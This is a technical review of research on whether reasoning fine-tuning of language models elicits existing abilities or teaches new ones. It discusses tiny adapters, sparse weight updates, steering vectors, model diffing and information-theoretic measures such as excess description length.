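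The researchers also used reinforcement learning on harder problems. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised the model's score from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500 and from 3.3% to 16.0% on the 2024 AIME. Full fine-tuning reached 78.2% and 20.0%. The exact gains are uncertain because the baselines and the full fine-tuning scores come from the other group's evaluation. Even so, the 13 numbers produced most of full fine-tuning's improvement on competition mathematics, at least for a 7-billion-weight model whose best AIME score was six problems out of 30. The score gains in LIMO and s1 were much larger.

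### Why supervised fine-tuning needs a larger change

LIMO and s1 used supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* reports that supervised fine-tuning has to train 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters as reinforcement learning to reach the same performance, and that it worked best with at least a million. The 13-parameter result came from reinforcement learning, so it can't be used as evidence about training on traces.

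The researchers' explanation is that supervised fine-tuning cannot separate the useful parts of a solution from the incidental ones. The loss covers every token, so the student has to learn the author's wording and layout along with the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A habit that doesn't affect correctness appears about as often in rewarded attempts as in unrewarded ones, so its effects on the weights tend to cancel out over many attempts.

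An experiment by Tan and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained the same adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, already got 77% of such sums right, and both methods raised this to about 94% or 95%. By the researchers' measure, the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples after supervised fine-tuning and about 57 after reinforcement learning. That difference is trivial for an adapter with 2.2 million trained numbers, but 193 bits would nearly fill TinyLoRA's 26 bytes (208 bits).

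They also planted secrets, such as a random two-digit code for an invented user, in another training set. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none of it, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so almost never received a reward. The model could not have known the codes before training, so this is a simple case of new learning through a small adapter.

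Small adapters may also work well in reinforcement learning because there is little to store. A right-or-wrong reward conveys at most about one bit of information per attempt. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards conveyed at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for its model, Llama-3.1-8B, has about 3 million trainable parameters and did as well as full fine-tuning. By this reasoning, rank 1 should be enough whether training elicits an existing ability or teaches a new one.

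Another possible explanation is that the supervised examples, GSM8K's own human-written answers, were a poor match for the model. Those answers helped Chandra and colleagues' small models less than model-written ones did. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* acknowledges that the results might change if the model trained on its own outputs. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning on the same answers worked better with a larger adapter. A better comparison would be to train the 13 parameters on the model's own correct solutions, and then on long traces from a teacher.

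Another possibility is that the smallest adapters mainly change how much the model writes. The TinyLoRA paper suggests that the model already has the knowledge it needs for GSM8K, and that training a few numbers may be enough to make it write longer answers. In the paper's experiments on harder problems, models whose adapters had more trained numbers tended to write longer responses and earn higher rewards.

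In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that their adapters mostly learned the form of a reasoned answer, which they call rapid format adaptation. They used reinforcement learning to train adapters for a 1.5-billion-weight model. The best version raised the model's average on six tests from 41.2% to 50.6% and cost about $9 to train and evaluate. They base their interpretation on when the best results came, which was shortly before or around the point where answer length and the score for correct formatting became unstable. Accuracy had no such turning point. However, DeepSeek had already distilled this model from R1, so it could write long solutions before Wang and colleagues trained the adapters. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about where that ability came from.

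### How many weights training changes when it is free to change them all

Adapters show how small a change can be if researchers restrict it. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training without such a restriction. It counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and related methods left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%.

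Repeat training runs updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The other weights evidently didn't need to change, since in one case the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the unrestricted one 69.8%. More than 90% of the two models' weights were the same.

Changing a small share of a model's weights can still mean changing a large number of them. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning left 86% of DeepSeek-V3-Base's weights unchanged when it produced R1-Zero. The model has 671 billion weights, so about 94 billion did change, more than 10,000 times the number of weights in Ward and colleagues' adapter. The changes also aren't as simple as a low-rank adapter's. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the difference between the old and new weight matrices had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

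Rounding may partly explain the unchanged weights. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02, for example, stays the same unless training moves it by about 0.00008. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning would change most weights, but its steps are usually so small that rounding removes them. Supervised fine-tuning typically takes larger steps. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that the underlying cause is instead the structure left by pretraining, which steers reinforcement learning away from the weights that matter most to a matrix's strongest directions. On this account, rounding only makes that bias easier to see.

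Mukherjee and colleagues think the number of weights that change depends mainly on the training text. A model doesn't need to change much when it trains on text close to what it already writes. They found that supervised fine-tuning also changed few weights when the examples were the model's own successful answers. If they are right, the number of changed weights is related to elicitation, since it partly reflects how unfamiliar the examples were. Traces from a stronger teacher are less familiar, so they should change more weights.

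But training can change far more weights than it needs to. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning alters nearly all of them, yet Ward and colleagues got most of the benefit from a rank-1 adapter, and the 29-trace experiment on the same model also worked with very few trained parameters. Widespread changes are therefore no better evidence of new learning than small adapters are of elicitation.

### Changing only the output layer

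Researchers can limit where the weights change instead of how much they change. The last matrix in a language model, its output layer, converts the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Changing only this matrix affects which token the model picks but not how it processes the preceding text. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changing only this matrix.

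In one experiment, researchers trained only the output layer of the pretrained Llama-2 models to match the token probabilities of the official chat versions. This removed toxic and unsafe answers as completely as the chat versions' full training had. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight model from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version. The 13-billion-weight model rose from 6.6% to 22.6%, compared with 32.4%. On average, training only the output layer produced 58% of the chat versions' gain in mathematics.

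The models' answers help to explain why the new output layer improved results but didn't match the chat version. Asked for the total price of some pastries, the original model added the three unit prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost", worked out the price of each item correctly, then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat version got the correct total, 694. A different choice of words can lead a model into a better method, because the model has to continue from what it has written, but it can't correct a sum if the model's internal state doesn't contain the right digit.

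Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for reasoning is more than superficial. But changing only the output layer, as they did, is a poor way to find a small change. That layer has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B, roughly 16 times as many as Ward and colleagues trained in their adapter for a much larger model. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on another 7-billion-weight model, it produced neither a compact change nor high accuracy on GSM8K, and other methods did better with less information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a single layer at the end can extract it. An ability could be fully present in a model and still need small changes to the middle layers to bring it out. Chen and colleagues' experiment also concerns chat tuning, so it doesn't show how much an output layer could capture of the benefit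 from long reasoning traces.

### Moving a change to another model

If fine-tuning only switches on an existing ability, the same weight change might switch it on in related models. To test this, researchers can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and add the difference to another model with the same architecture. Chen and colleagues did something similar for safety, adding their output-layer change to a chat model that had lost its safety training through further fine-tuning. This restored 88% of the effect without lowering the model's general knowledge score. Moving the change to a larger model was harder because the two models' internal states don't correspond, so the researchers had to train the change in a form that didn't depend on those states.

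*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning on different tasks changed the weights in similar directions, while reinforcement learning changed them in almost unrelated directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), which studies how to merge fine-tuned models, also finds that reinforcement learning changes the weights of different models in different directions. Yet when Mukherjee and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in random seed, the runs overlapped in about 60% of the weights they changed, compared with 37% expected by chance. These findings are compatible, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

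This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning works by making one particular change to the model. It fits better with the TinyLoRA result, where random directions were good enough, which suggests that many different changes can improve a model's reasoning. The shared direction in supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because it could reflect a common reasoning ability or just the habit of answering in the style of a worked example.

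Successful transfer wouldn't settle the question either, because the added weights could themselves contain a new skill. Researchers could test this better by training an adapter on reasoning traces using the final pretrained model, then adding it to copies saved earlier in pretraining. If the adapter contained the skill, it might help even a copy trained on little mathematics. If it only brought out what pretraining had taught, it should help only copies that had already learned the relevant mathematics. The adapter might also fail on earlier copies because their internal states differ from those it was trained on, so researchers would need to compare it with a second adapter trained on something unrelated to reasoning.

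## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

It's hard to tell what fine-tuning does from the number of weights it changes. Researchers can learn more by comparing the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version as they process text. If shifting the base model's activations in a few directions makes it reason like the fine-tuned one, the base model probably already had most of the mechanisms it needed. Shifting activations this way has worked well for models trained with reinforcement learning, but much less well for models distilled from a teacher, which are closer to LIMO and s1.

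### Activations, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. These depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. In Qwen2.5-32B, each list has 5,120 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions.

A steering vector is a direction in that space. Researchers add it to the activations while the model writes, to make some behaviour more or less likely. A common way to find one is to average the activations at points where the behaviour occurs and subtract the overall average:

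v = (mean activation where the model backtracks) − (mean activation overall).

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found steering vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples in three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On 50 new problems, adding a vector made the models show the corresponding behavior more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The experiment covered only distilled models, so it doesn't show whether their base models had the same vectors.

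A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing a behaviour in advance. It is a small network that learns a list of directions d₁ to d_n and approximates each activation x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + … + z_n d_n,

where b is a fixed offset and only a few of the z values are nonzero at a time. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as an expression of doubt.

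### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

The same group combined these tools in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). They used a form of model diffing (comparing two models' internals) in which they tried to rebuild the fine-tuned model's performance from the base model.

They first sort the fine-tuned model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. They average its activations over each sentence it writes, then train a sparse autoencoder on these averages with so few directions that each has to cover a common kind of sentence. Another language model then names the categories, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Numeric Calculation Steps".

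The categories are fairly stable. When Venhoff and colleagues trained one 15-category autoencoder from five random starting points, two runs shared 93% of their categories on average. A person who labelled the 15 categories without seeing the model's labels agreed with the model fully on eight and partly on six. The person tended to name a topic ("Calculate physical properties") where the model named a type of reasoning ("Applying Known Formulas"), so some categories may reflect subject matter.

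The researchers then train a steering vector for each category in the base model, keeping the model's weights frozen. In the current version of the method, they run the base model on solutions written by the fine-tuned model and find the tokens that the base model would not have produced. Training then adjusts the vector for the relevant category to make the base model produce those tokens.

Finally, the base model writes its own answer while the fine-tuned model follows along. The fine-tuned model's activations determine which kind of step should come next, and a program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. Across the pairs of models tested, this happened at between 5% and 23% of tokens on MATH500. The measure of success is the share of the gap that this hybrid recovers:

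(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (fine-tuned accuracy − base accuracy).

In one example, the problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Without steering, the base model got it wrong. With steering, it first gave a maximum of 1, then flagged this as too low, tried other values and found a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which give the correct answer of 17. It didn't prove that 17 was the maximum.

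### How the result changed between versions

The first version, from October 2025, tested five pairs of models. Four of the fine-tuned models were DeepSeek's students of R1, and the fifth was QwQ-32B, which the paper described as trained by reinforcement learning. These were the results on MATH500:

| Fine-tuned model | Base model | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
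| R1 student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18 |
| R1 student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 4 |
| R1 student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58 |
| R1 student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 |

Venhoff and colleagues concluded that base models already have the reasoning mechanisms, and that training mainly teaches a model when to use them. But much of their headline figure, the 91% for QwQ, had little to do with timing. They had also trained a general vector to capture what the fine-tuned model's solutions had in common, such as writing in the first person. That vector alone raised the base model from 63.4% to 76.8%, nearly two thirds of the hybrid's gain. Adding the category vectors at random raised the score to 77.8%, and using the fine-tuned model to time them raised it to 84.4%, so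 timing accounted for only about seven points.

The fine-tuned model decided when to steer and also helped choose the tokens. The program tried each push at several strengths and kept the resulting token to which the fine-tuned model gave the highest probability. This selection could have helped a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a base model nearly matched its trained version when the trained version chose about 4% of the tokens. But selection can't explain the hybrid's whole result, because the hybrid reached only 77.2% when random directions replaced the trained vectors.

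In the revised version, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Venhoff and colleagues added four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which have 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights and were trained to reason with reinforcement learning. They also reclassified QwQ as a model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They now use a small trained network to set the strength of each push, and they train the vectors on solutions to 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

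The hybrid now recovers about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for the distilled students. Even for the 14- and 32-billion-weight students, it recovers only about 15–20%, down from more than half on MATH500 in the first version. Several parts of the method changed at once, so we can't tell which caused the drop. The first version's results for these students may have depended on letting the fine-tuned model choose between tokens.

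The paper's title hasn't changed, but it now describes reinforcement learning better than distillation. If a distilled student had learned only when to use the base model's existing mechanisms, triggering those mechanisms in the base model at the right times should have recovered most of the student's advantage.

The 76% may also include some fairly trivial elicitation. The base model gets only the question, while the fine-tuned models are told to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so part of the gap could come from the prompt or the answer format. For the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model, 28% of the steering on MATH500 went to the category for stating an answer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning, found that a vector in the last layer mostly made the model more likely to open with words such as "To" or "Step".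 Starting the answer with one of those words was enough to produce about three quarters of that vector's gain.

### Did distillation install new mechanisms?

Venhoff and colleagues think the low figure for distilled students means that distillation adds reasoning mechanisms the base model lacks. If they are right, and the same is true for small datasets, LIMO and s1 involve more than elicitation.

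Some studies of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, support the same conclusion. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) mapped the heads that contribute to a model's answers on competition problems. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation brought many additional heads into use, and most stayed in use for the rest of training. Reinforcement learning brought in fewer and often dropped them again.

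However, a newly active head isn't necessarily a new ability. Park and colleagues mapped each model using its own typical way of starting an answer, so some heads may show up only because the text is different. They also switched off five to ten of the heads in two of DeepSeek's distilled students. The smaller student's score on the 2024 AIME fell from nine problems to eight, but the larger one's rose from 12 to 16. If those heads contained the new reasoning mechanisms, the larger student should have got worse.

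*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning kept 52% of the attention heads that the base model used for a task, while reinforcement learning kept 68%. Much of this overlap could be accidental, because the circuits (the sets of heads used for the task) are so large. The supervised model's circuit contained 46% of all the heads in the model, so a random selection of that size would have kept about 46% of the original ones. Either supervised fine-tuning reorganised the model almost completely, or the method isn't very good at identifying the heads that matter.

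A less dramatic explanation for the 11% is that steering vectors are too weak to reproduce a teacher's style. A model trained by reinforcement learning still writes much like its base model, but a model distilled from R1 learns to write like R1. Many of the tokens its base model would not have chosen will belong to phrases such as "Okay, so I need to", and training a vector to produce those phrases won't improve the mathematics much.

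The 14-billion-weight student seems to fit this explanation. On MATH500, 82% of its steering went to restating the problem and 17% to remarks about its own thinking. The 32-billion-weight student had a more useful mix, with 41% going to evaluating expressions, but its recovery was still low. The distilled students also received at least as much steering as most of the models trained by reinforcement learning, so a lack of steering doesn't explain their low recovery.

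The training text for the vectors may also have been too short. Venhoff and colleagues cut each solution at 2,048 tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's student models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights averaged about 4,800 and 3,600 tokens per answer on MATH500. If the larger students' solutions are about as long, the vectors were trained mostly on the first half of each solution, and that text may have left out much of the checking that comes later.

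The result also says little about small datasets, because DeepSeek's 800,000 examples could install mechanisms that a few hundred traces could not.

To separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of the teacher's style, one could repeat the analysis on a student like the one Kim and colleagues made by fine-tuning a base model on answers from its own RL-trained version. If steering recovered most of that student's gain, the low figure for R1's students would be due to R1's style or knowledge, or to the amount of data. If it recovered little, supervised fine-tuning itself would be the more likely cause.

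### A direction the base model has but does not use

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a narrower experiment, on backtracking alone. The researchers had an R1 student based on Llama-3.1-8B answer 300 prompts and marked where it backtracked. They then ran both the student and the original Llama on this text and recorded their activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence. From these activations, they derived one backtracking vector for each model.

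The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Ward and colleagues added either vector to the student's activations, the student wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The vector from the base model worked about as well as the student's own, and its effect didn't come simply from raising the score of the word "wait". But neither vector made the base model write these words much more often at any strength they tried.

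Supporters of elicitation can point out that the base model already had the direction. The text just before the student backtracked produced a recognisable pattern in the base model, which had never trained on R1's traces, so fine-tuning didn't have to create that pattern from scratch.

People who think fine-tuning teaches something new can point out that the base model had the pattern but didn't act on it. If a car has a sensor for low oil pressure but no warning light, connecting a light to the sensor gives the car a new function. Similarly, fine-tuning may have connected an existing pattern to a new response. The pattern may represent something ordinary, such as uncertainty, which a model would track just to predict text well.

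This result supports the weaker elicitation claim, that fine-tuning reuses old parts, but is evidence against the stronger claim that it adds no new operations. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a different vector might have made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues also found that the direction was active in many passages without backtracking and sometimes inactive when the student did backtrack, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

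Zhu and colleagues, who had found that pretrained Qwen models reflect, though rarely, had more success steering a base model. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with a reflection vector made in much the same way raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 56.8% on MATH500 and from 3.9% to 16.1% on the 2024 AIME. Adding "wait" to force the model to continue raised its MATH500 accuracy only to 46.0%.

The models may explain the difference, since Qwen tends to reflect more readily than Llama before any reasoning fine-tuning. The methods also differ. Ward and colleagues added the same push everywhere, while Zhu and colleagues scaled the push by how far the activations already pointed in that direction, so they amplified an existing signal. They report accuracy and length for the steered base models, but not how often the models reflected. The answers on MATH500 were about twice as long, so the extra writing may have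 helped even without more reflection.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compared a fine-tuned model with its base model using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models and shows which ones they share. Many of the features that made the fine-tuned model more or less likely to write "wait" were also in the base model, but some of those that made it less likely were only in the fine-tuned model. Some of the features that influenced "wait" also affected whether the model finished or kept reasoning. This suggests that fine-tuning reuses existing features and adds new ones.

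### Students trained on about a thousand traces

Nobody seems to have published constructive model diffing on a student trained on only about 1,000 traces. The closest work is on a rank-1 adapter that Ward and colleagues trained on the s1.1 traces. Parts of the adapter respond to recognisable text such as "Wait" or mathematical symbols. When they removed the adapter's changes to the attention layers, the model did worse but still beat the base model. When they instead removed its changes to the other layers, which process each token separately, the model did badly on all three tests and fell below the base model on one. Studies of attention heads alone could therefore miss much of what training on a small set of traces changes.

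They also tried using the adapter's directions as steering vectors, but the results were inconclusive. The vectors had to be more than 50 times their normal size to have a noticeable effect, and the model then often wrote "Wait". In the backtracking experiment, even random noise made the student write "wait" more often, so very large vectors may simply disturb the model.

A different method might suit these small students better. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them when it writes. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) gave a base model the stored results of its fine-tuned version, so the fine-tuned model in effect read the prompt and the base model wrote the answer. They did this for 12 narrow tasks, using instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion weights as the base models.

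When given the fine-tuned model's internal representation of the prompt, the base models answered in German, refused harmless requests, or reasoned step by step even when told not to. They mostly didn't gain trained skills such as extracting records from text in a fixed format. Fine-tuning seems to have changed behaviors like answering in German largely through how the model processed the prompt, and the skills through how it generated the answer. Loos and Eberle suggest that for those behaviors, fine-tuning works like a learned steering vector that brings out something the base model can already do.

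The same swap would be a useful test of LIMO or s1. If the base model solved many more AIME problems after the fine-tuned model had processed the question, that would be strong evidence for elicitation, because the base model would still generate all of the written reasoning. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the fine-tuned model's influence could fade over a trace of several thousand tokens. Loos and Eberle found that it faded over the course of step-by-step answers, which were probably far shorter.

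## How much information does fine-tuning add?

A few hundred traces, a rank-1 adapter and a steering vector all look like small changes to a model, but they are hard to compare because examples, weights and directions are different units. In 2026, two groups proposed using bits to measure what fine-tuning adds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model learns from its training examples that also helps it predict new ones.

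### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T as a range of possible questions, the probability of each one, and a rule for scoring the answers. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. A program that solves 90% of school word problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. It could be much shorter if it could use a language model, so they also define complexity for programs that have access to a model's weights, θ:

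C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) for which score(P, θ) ≥ δ.

The weights don't count towards the length. The information that the model contains about the task is the task's complexity without a model minus C(T_δ | θ). In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are very complex without a pretrained model and fairly simple with one.

The task has to cover a range of problems, because a program could memorise the answers to a single exam. An AIME answer takes about 10 bits to write down, so a program could store all 30 answers from one year in about 300 bits and get full marks without doing any mathematics.

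No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on the complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write their programs in Python. They count the length of the script and any data it loads, but not Python's libraries.

Each of the usual ways to adapt a model is then a kind of program. A fine-tuning program contains the training examples, trains the model on them and then answers the test questions. An adapter program contains the trained numbers, usually at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model. A prompt program contains some text and puts it in front of every question.

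The program uses the model to compress any text it contains. If the model gives the next token a probability p, storing that token takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The program encodes each batch of examples using the model from just before training on that batch, so later examples take fewer bits if earlier ones made them easier to predict. The group's mathematics training set has 395,000 examples but compresses to only about 30 million bits, or fewer than 100 per example.

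### Program lengths for school mathematics

The group tested many programs of each kind on three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). In the table, "pretrained" means the model at the end of the main pretraining stage, before mid-training. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
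|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, pretrained | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, pretrained | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | GSM8K | 5 million bits | 67.6% (its best) |
| SmolLM3, pretrained | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% (its best) |
| SmolLM3, post-trained | GSM8K | about 10,000 bits | close to 82.8% (its best) |
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | English to French | 3,992 bits | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |

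Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. When the group replaced Olmo3-7B's pretrained weights with random ones, they could score no higher than 1.1% on GSM8K. The pretrained weights therefore supply most of what the task requires.

The 4,358-bit program scores 72.2% but takes up only 545 bytes, about as much as 90 words of plain text, and most of that is Python code. The script for a program that uses a prompt is 3,704 bits long, so if this program uses one, the compressed prompt takes up only about 650 bits.

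But much of the gain may have come from the answer format. The three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with an empty prompt. A pretrained model can lose marks just by continuing to write after it has answered, as OLMo-2 did in Mao and colleagues' experiments, and a short prompt could fix that without affecting the model's reasoning.

The 6.2-gigabyte figure is only an upper limit, so the true complexity could be far lower. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, which take up 48 billion bits (6 gigabytes) at 16 bits each, so the program almost certainly contains a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. The training data take up only 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should produce the same model at less than a thousandth of the length. The group tested programs that trained on the full dataset, but none did as well, which may be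 because the group didn't try them at the lowest learning rate it used for the full model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model's existing abilities much easier to reach. They point out that programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the post-trained models, and that the scripts alone make up much of that length. They acknowledge that both models' post-training data included GSM8K training problems, which could partly explain the result.

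Mid-training is another possible explanation, since it took place between the two compared copies of each model. SmolLM3's mid-training used 3.2 trillion tokens, about 85 times the number of unique tokens in its post-training. None of the programs tested brought the pretrained SmolLM3 close to 82.8%. The later training may have made an existing ability easier to reach, but it also raised the best score anyone has obtained from the model.

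### Short programs that teach

A short program can still teach a model something new, because the definition doesn't depend on how long the program runs. The rules of chess fit into a few kilobytes of code, and so does a procedure for learning a game through self-play. Together they make a short program that, given enough computing time, can turn a network with random weights and no knowledge of chess into a strong player.

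Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring that the task be complex without a model, which would rule out chess. But they can't check that requirement for mathematics, which would require finding the shortest program that solves the problems without a pretrained model. They therefore have only upper limits on the information a model is missing about a task, and can't measure how much it contains.

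The programs they tested were much simpler than a self-play system, so this objection doesn't account for their results. But low complexity alone isn't enough to establish that a model already had an ability. Researchers also still haven't agreed on a number of bits below which a change counts as elicitation.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues start from the model's loss on each training example, measured just before the model trains on it. In bits, this loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to the correct response. A loss of 2 bits means a probability of 25%, and 0.5 bits means about 71%.

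They explain the sum of these losses by imagining two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the responses. She compresses the first response using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. He decodes it, and both train their models on it in exactly the same way. Alice then uses the updated model to compress the next response, and they repeat this for the remaining responses. At the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. The number of bits she sent is the sum of the losses.

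The programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues built store training examples in much the same way. However, some of what Alice sends would surprise even the finished model, such as whether a solution says "so" or "therefore" at a point where either would do. Excess description length (EDL) leaves this part out by subtracting the finished model's average loss on new examples, L_test, from each training loss ℓᵢ:

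EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test).

Suppose there are five training examples, with losses of 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 bits before each update, so Alice sends 5.1 bits in total. The finished model has a test loss of 0.5 bits per example, so it would need 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 bits for five new examples. EDL is the difference, 5.1 − 2.5 = 2.6 bits.

If the model trains on the same examples several times, as in LIMO and s1, EDL uses the training losses from the first pass and the test loss from the end of training. In this example, if further passes lowered the test loss to 0.3 bits, EDL would rise to 3.6 bits. If the model memorised the examples and its test loss rose to 1.2 bits, EDL would be −0.9 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse at new examples.

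### Random labels, decisive examples and format

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what EDL does and doesn't include. In one, every question has four possible answers and someone chooses the "correct" one at random. A well-calibrated model gives each answer a probability of 25%, so encoding the correct answers to 100 questions takes 200 bits. The model can memorise those answers, but encoding 100 new ones would still take 200 bits, so EDL is 200 − 200 = 0. Tan and colleagues found that a small adapter could store about 2 million bits of random text. EDL would exclude all of that because memorising random text doesn't help the model predict new text.

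Suppose the earlier learner, choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules, sees a "yes" that fits only one of them. Donoway and colleagues say that one example can add no more to EDL than the label can carry, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. That limit holds on average, but not for this answer. The learner had given "yes" a probability of one in 1,024, so its loss was 10 bits. If it can then predict every new answer with certainty, EDL is also 10 bits. An answer can rule out most of the possibilities only if it was very unlikely, and an unlikely answer has a high loss.

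Reasoning traces don't face this limit anyway, because each one contains thousands of tokens and can easily carry thousands of bits.

Format can also distort the measurement. If a task requires answers that begin "The answer is", the model learns those words from the first few examples, and its loss falls quickly even if it hasn't improved at the task. This drop can look like the rapid progress expected from elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer.

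EDL can also miss new knowledge that is rarely useful. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model a theorem that reduces its loss by 1 bit, but only on 1% of questions. The average loss on new examples then falls by just 0.01 bits, even though the theorem was entirely new to the model.

### Fast learning and prior knowledge

When the initial and final losses are fixed, EDL depends on how quickly the loss falls between them. The hypothetical learners below all start with a loss of 2.0 bits and finish with a test loss of 0.5 bits.

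| Learner | Losses before each update (bits) | Total (bits) | EDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Steady | 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Slow | 2.0, 1.9, 1.6, 1.1, 0.6 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

According to Donoway and colleagues, when fine-tuning elicits existing knowledge, the model learns what to do from one or two examples and later ones add less and less, so EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows. When fine-tuning teaches something new, EDL per example may rise at first. Their explanation is that a new skill can have several parts, and the model can't generalise properly until it has seen them all. If a skill has ten parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to see every part.

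A model that is good at learning new material, like the experienced pianist with a new piece, would also have a low EDL, so a low EDL alone doesn't show that fine-tuning elicited existing knowledge. EDL also depends on settings such as the learning rate, so the same model and data can give different results.

The best answer to this objection comes from experiments that vary what a model knows beforehand. *Bits That Count*, the experimental companion to the theory, covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It uses Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights, as well as a 1-billion-weight TinyStories model, a type trained on simple children's stories. When a model already had a capability, a few bits from a single example often brought out a large share of its best performance, whereas teaching it a new capability took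 orders of magnitude more bits.

Donoway and colleagues report that they could turn a teaching task into an elicitation task by first giving a model the relevant skill. In one case, they taught it multiplication written with the usual operator before measuring how it learned the target task. This reduced the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the training labels, EDL fell almost to zero, as the theory predicts.

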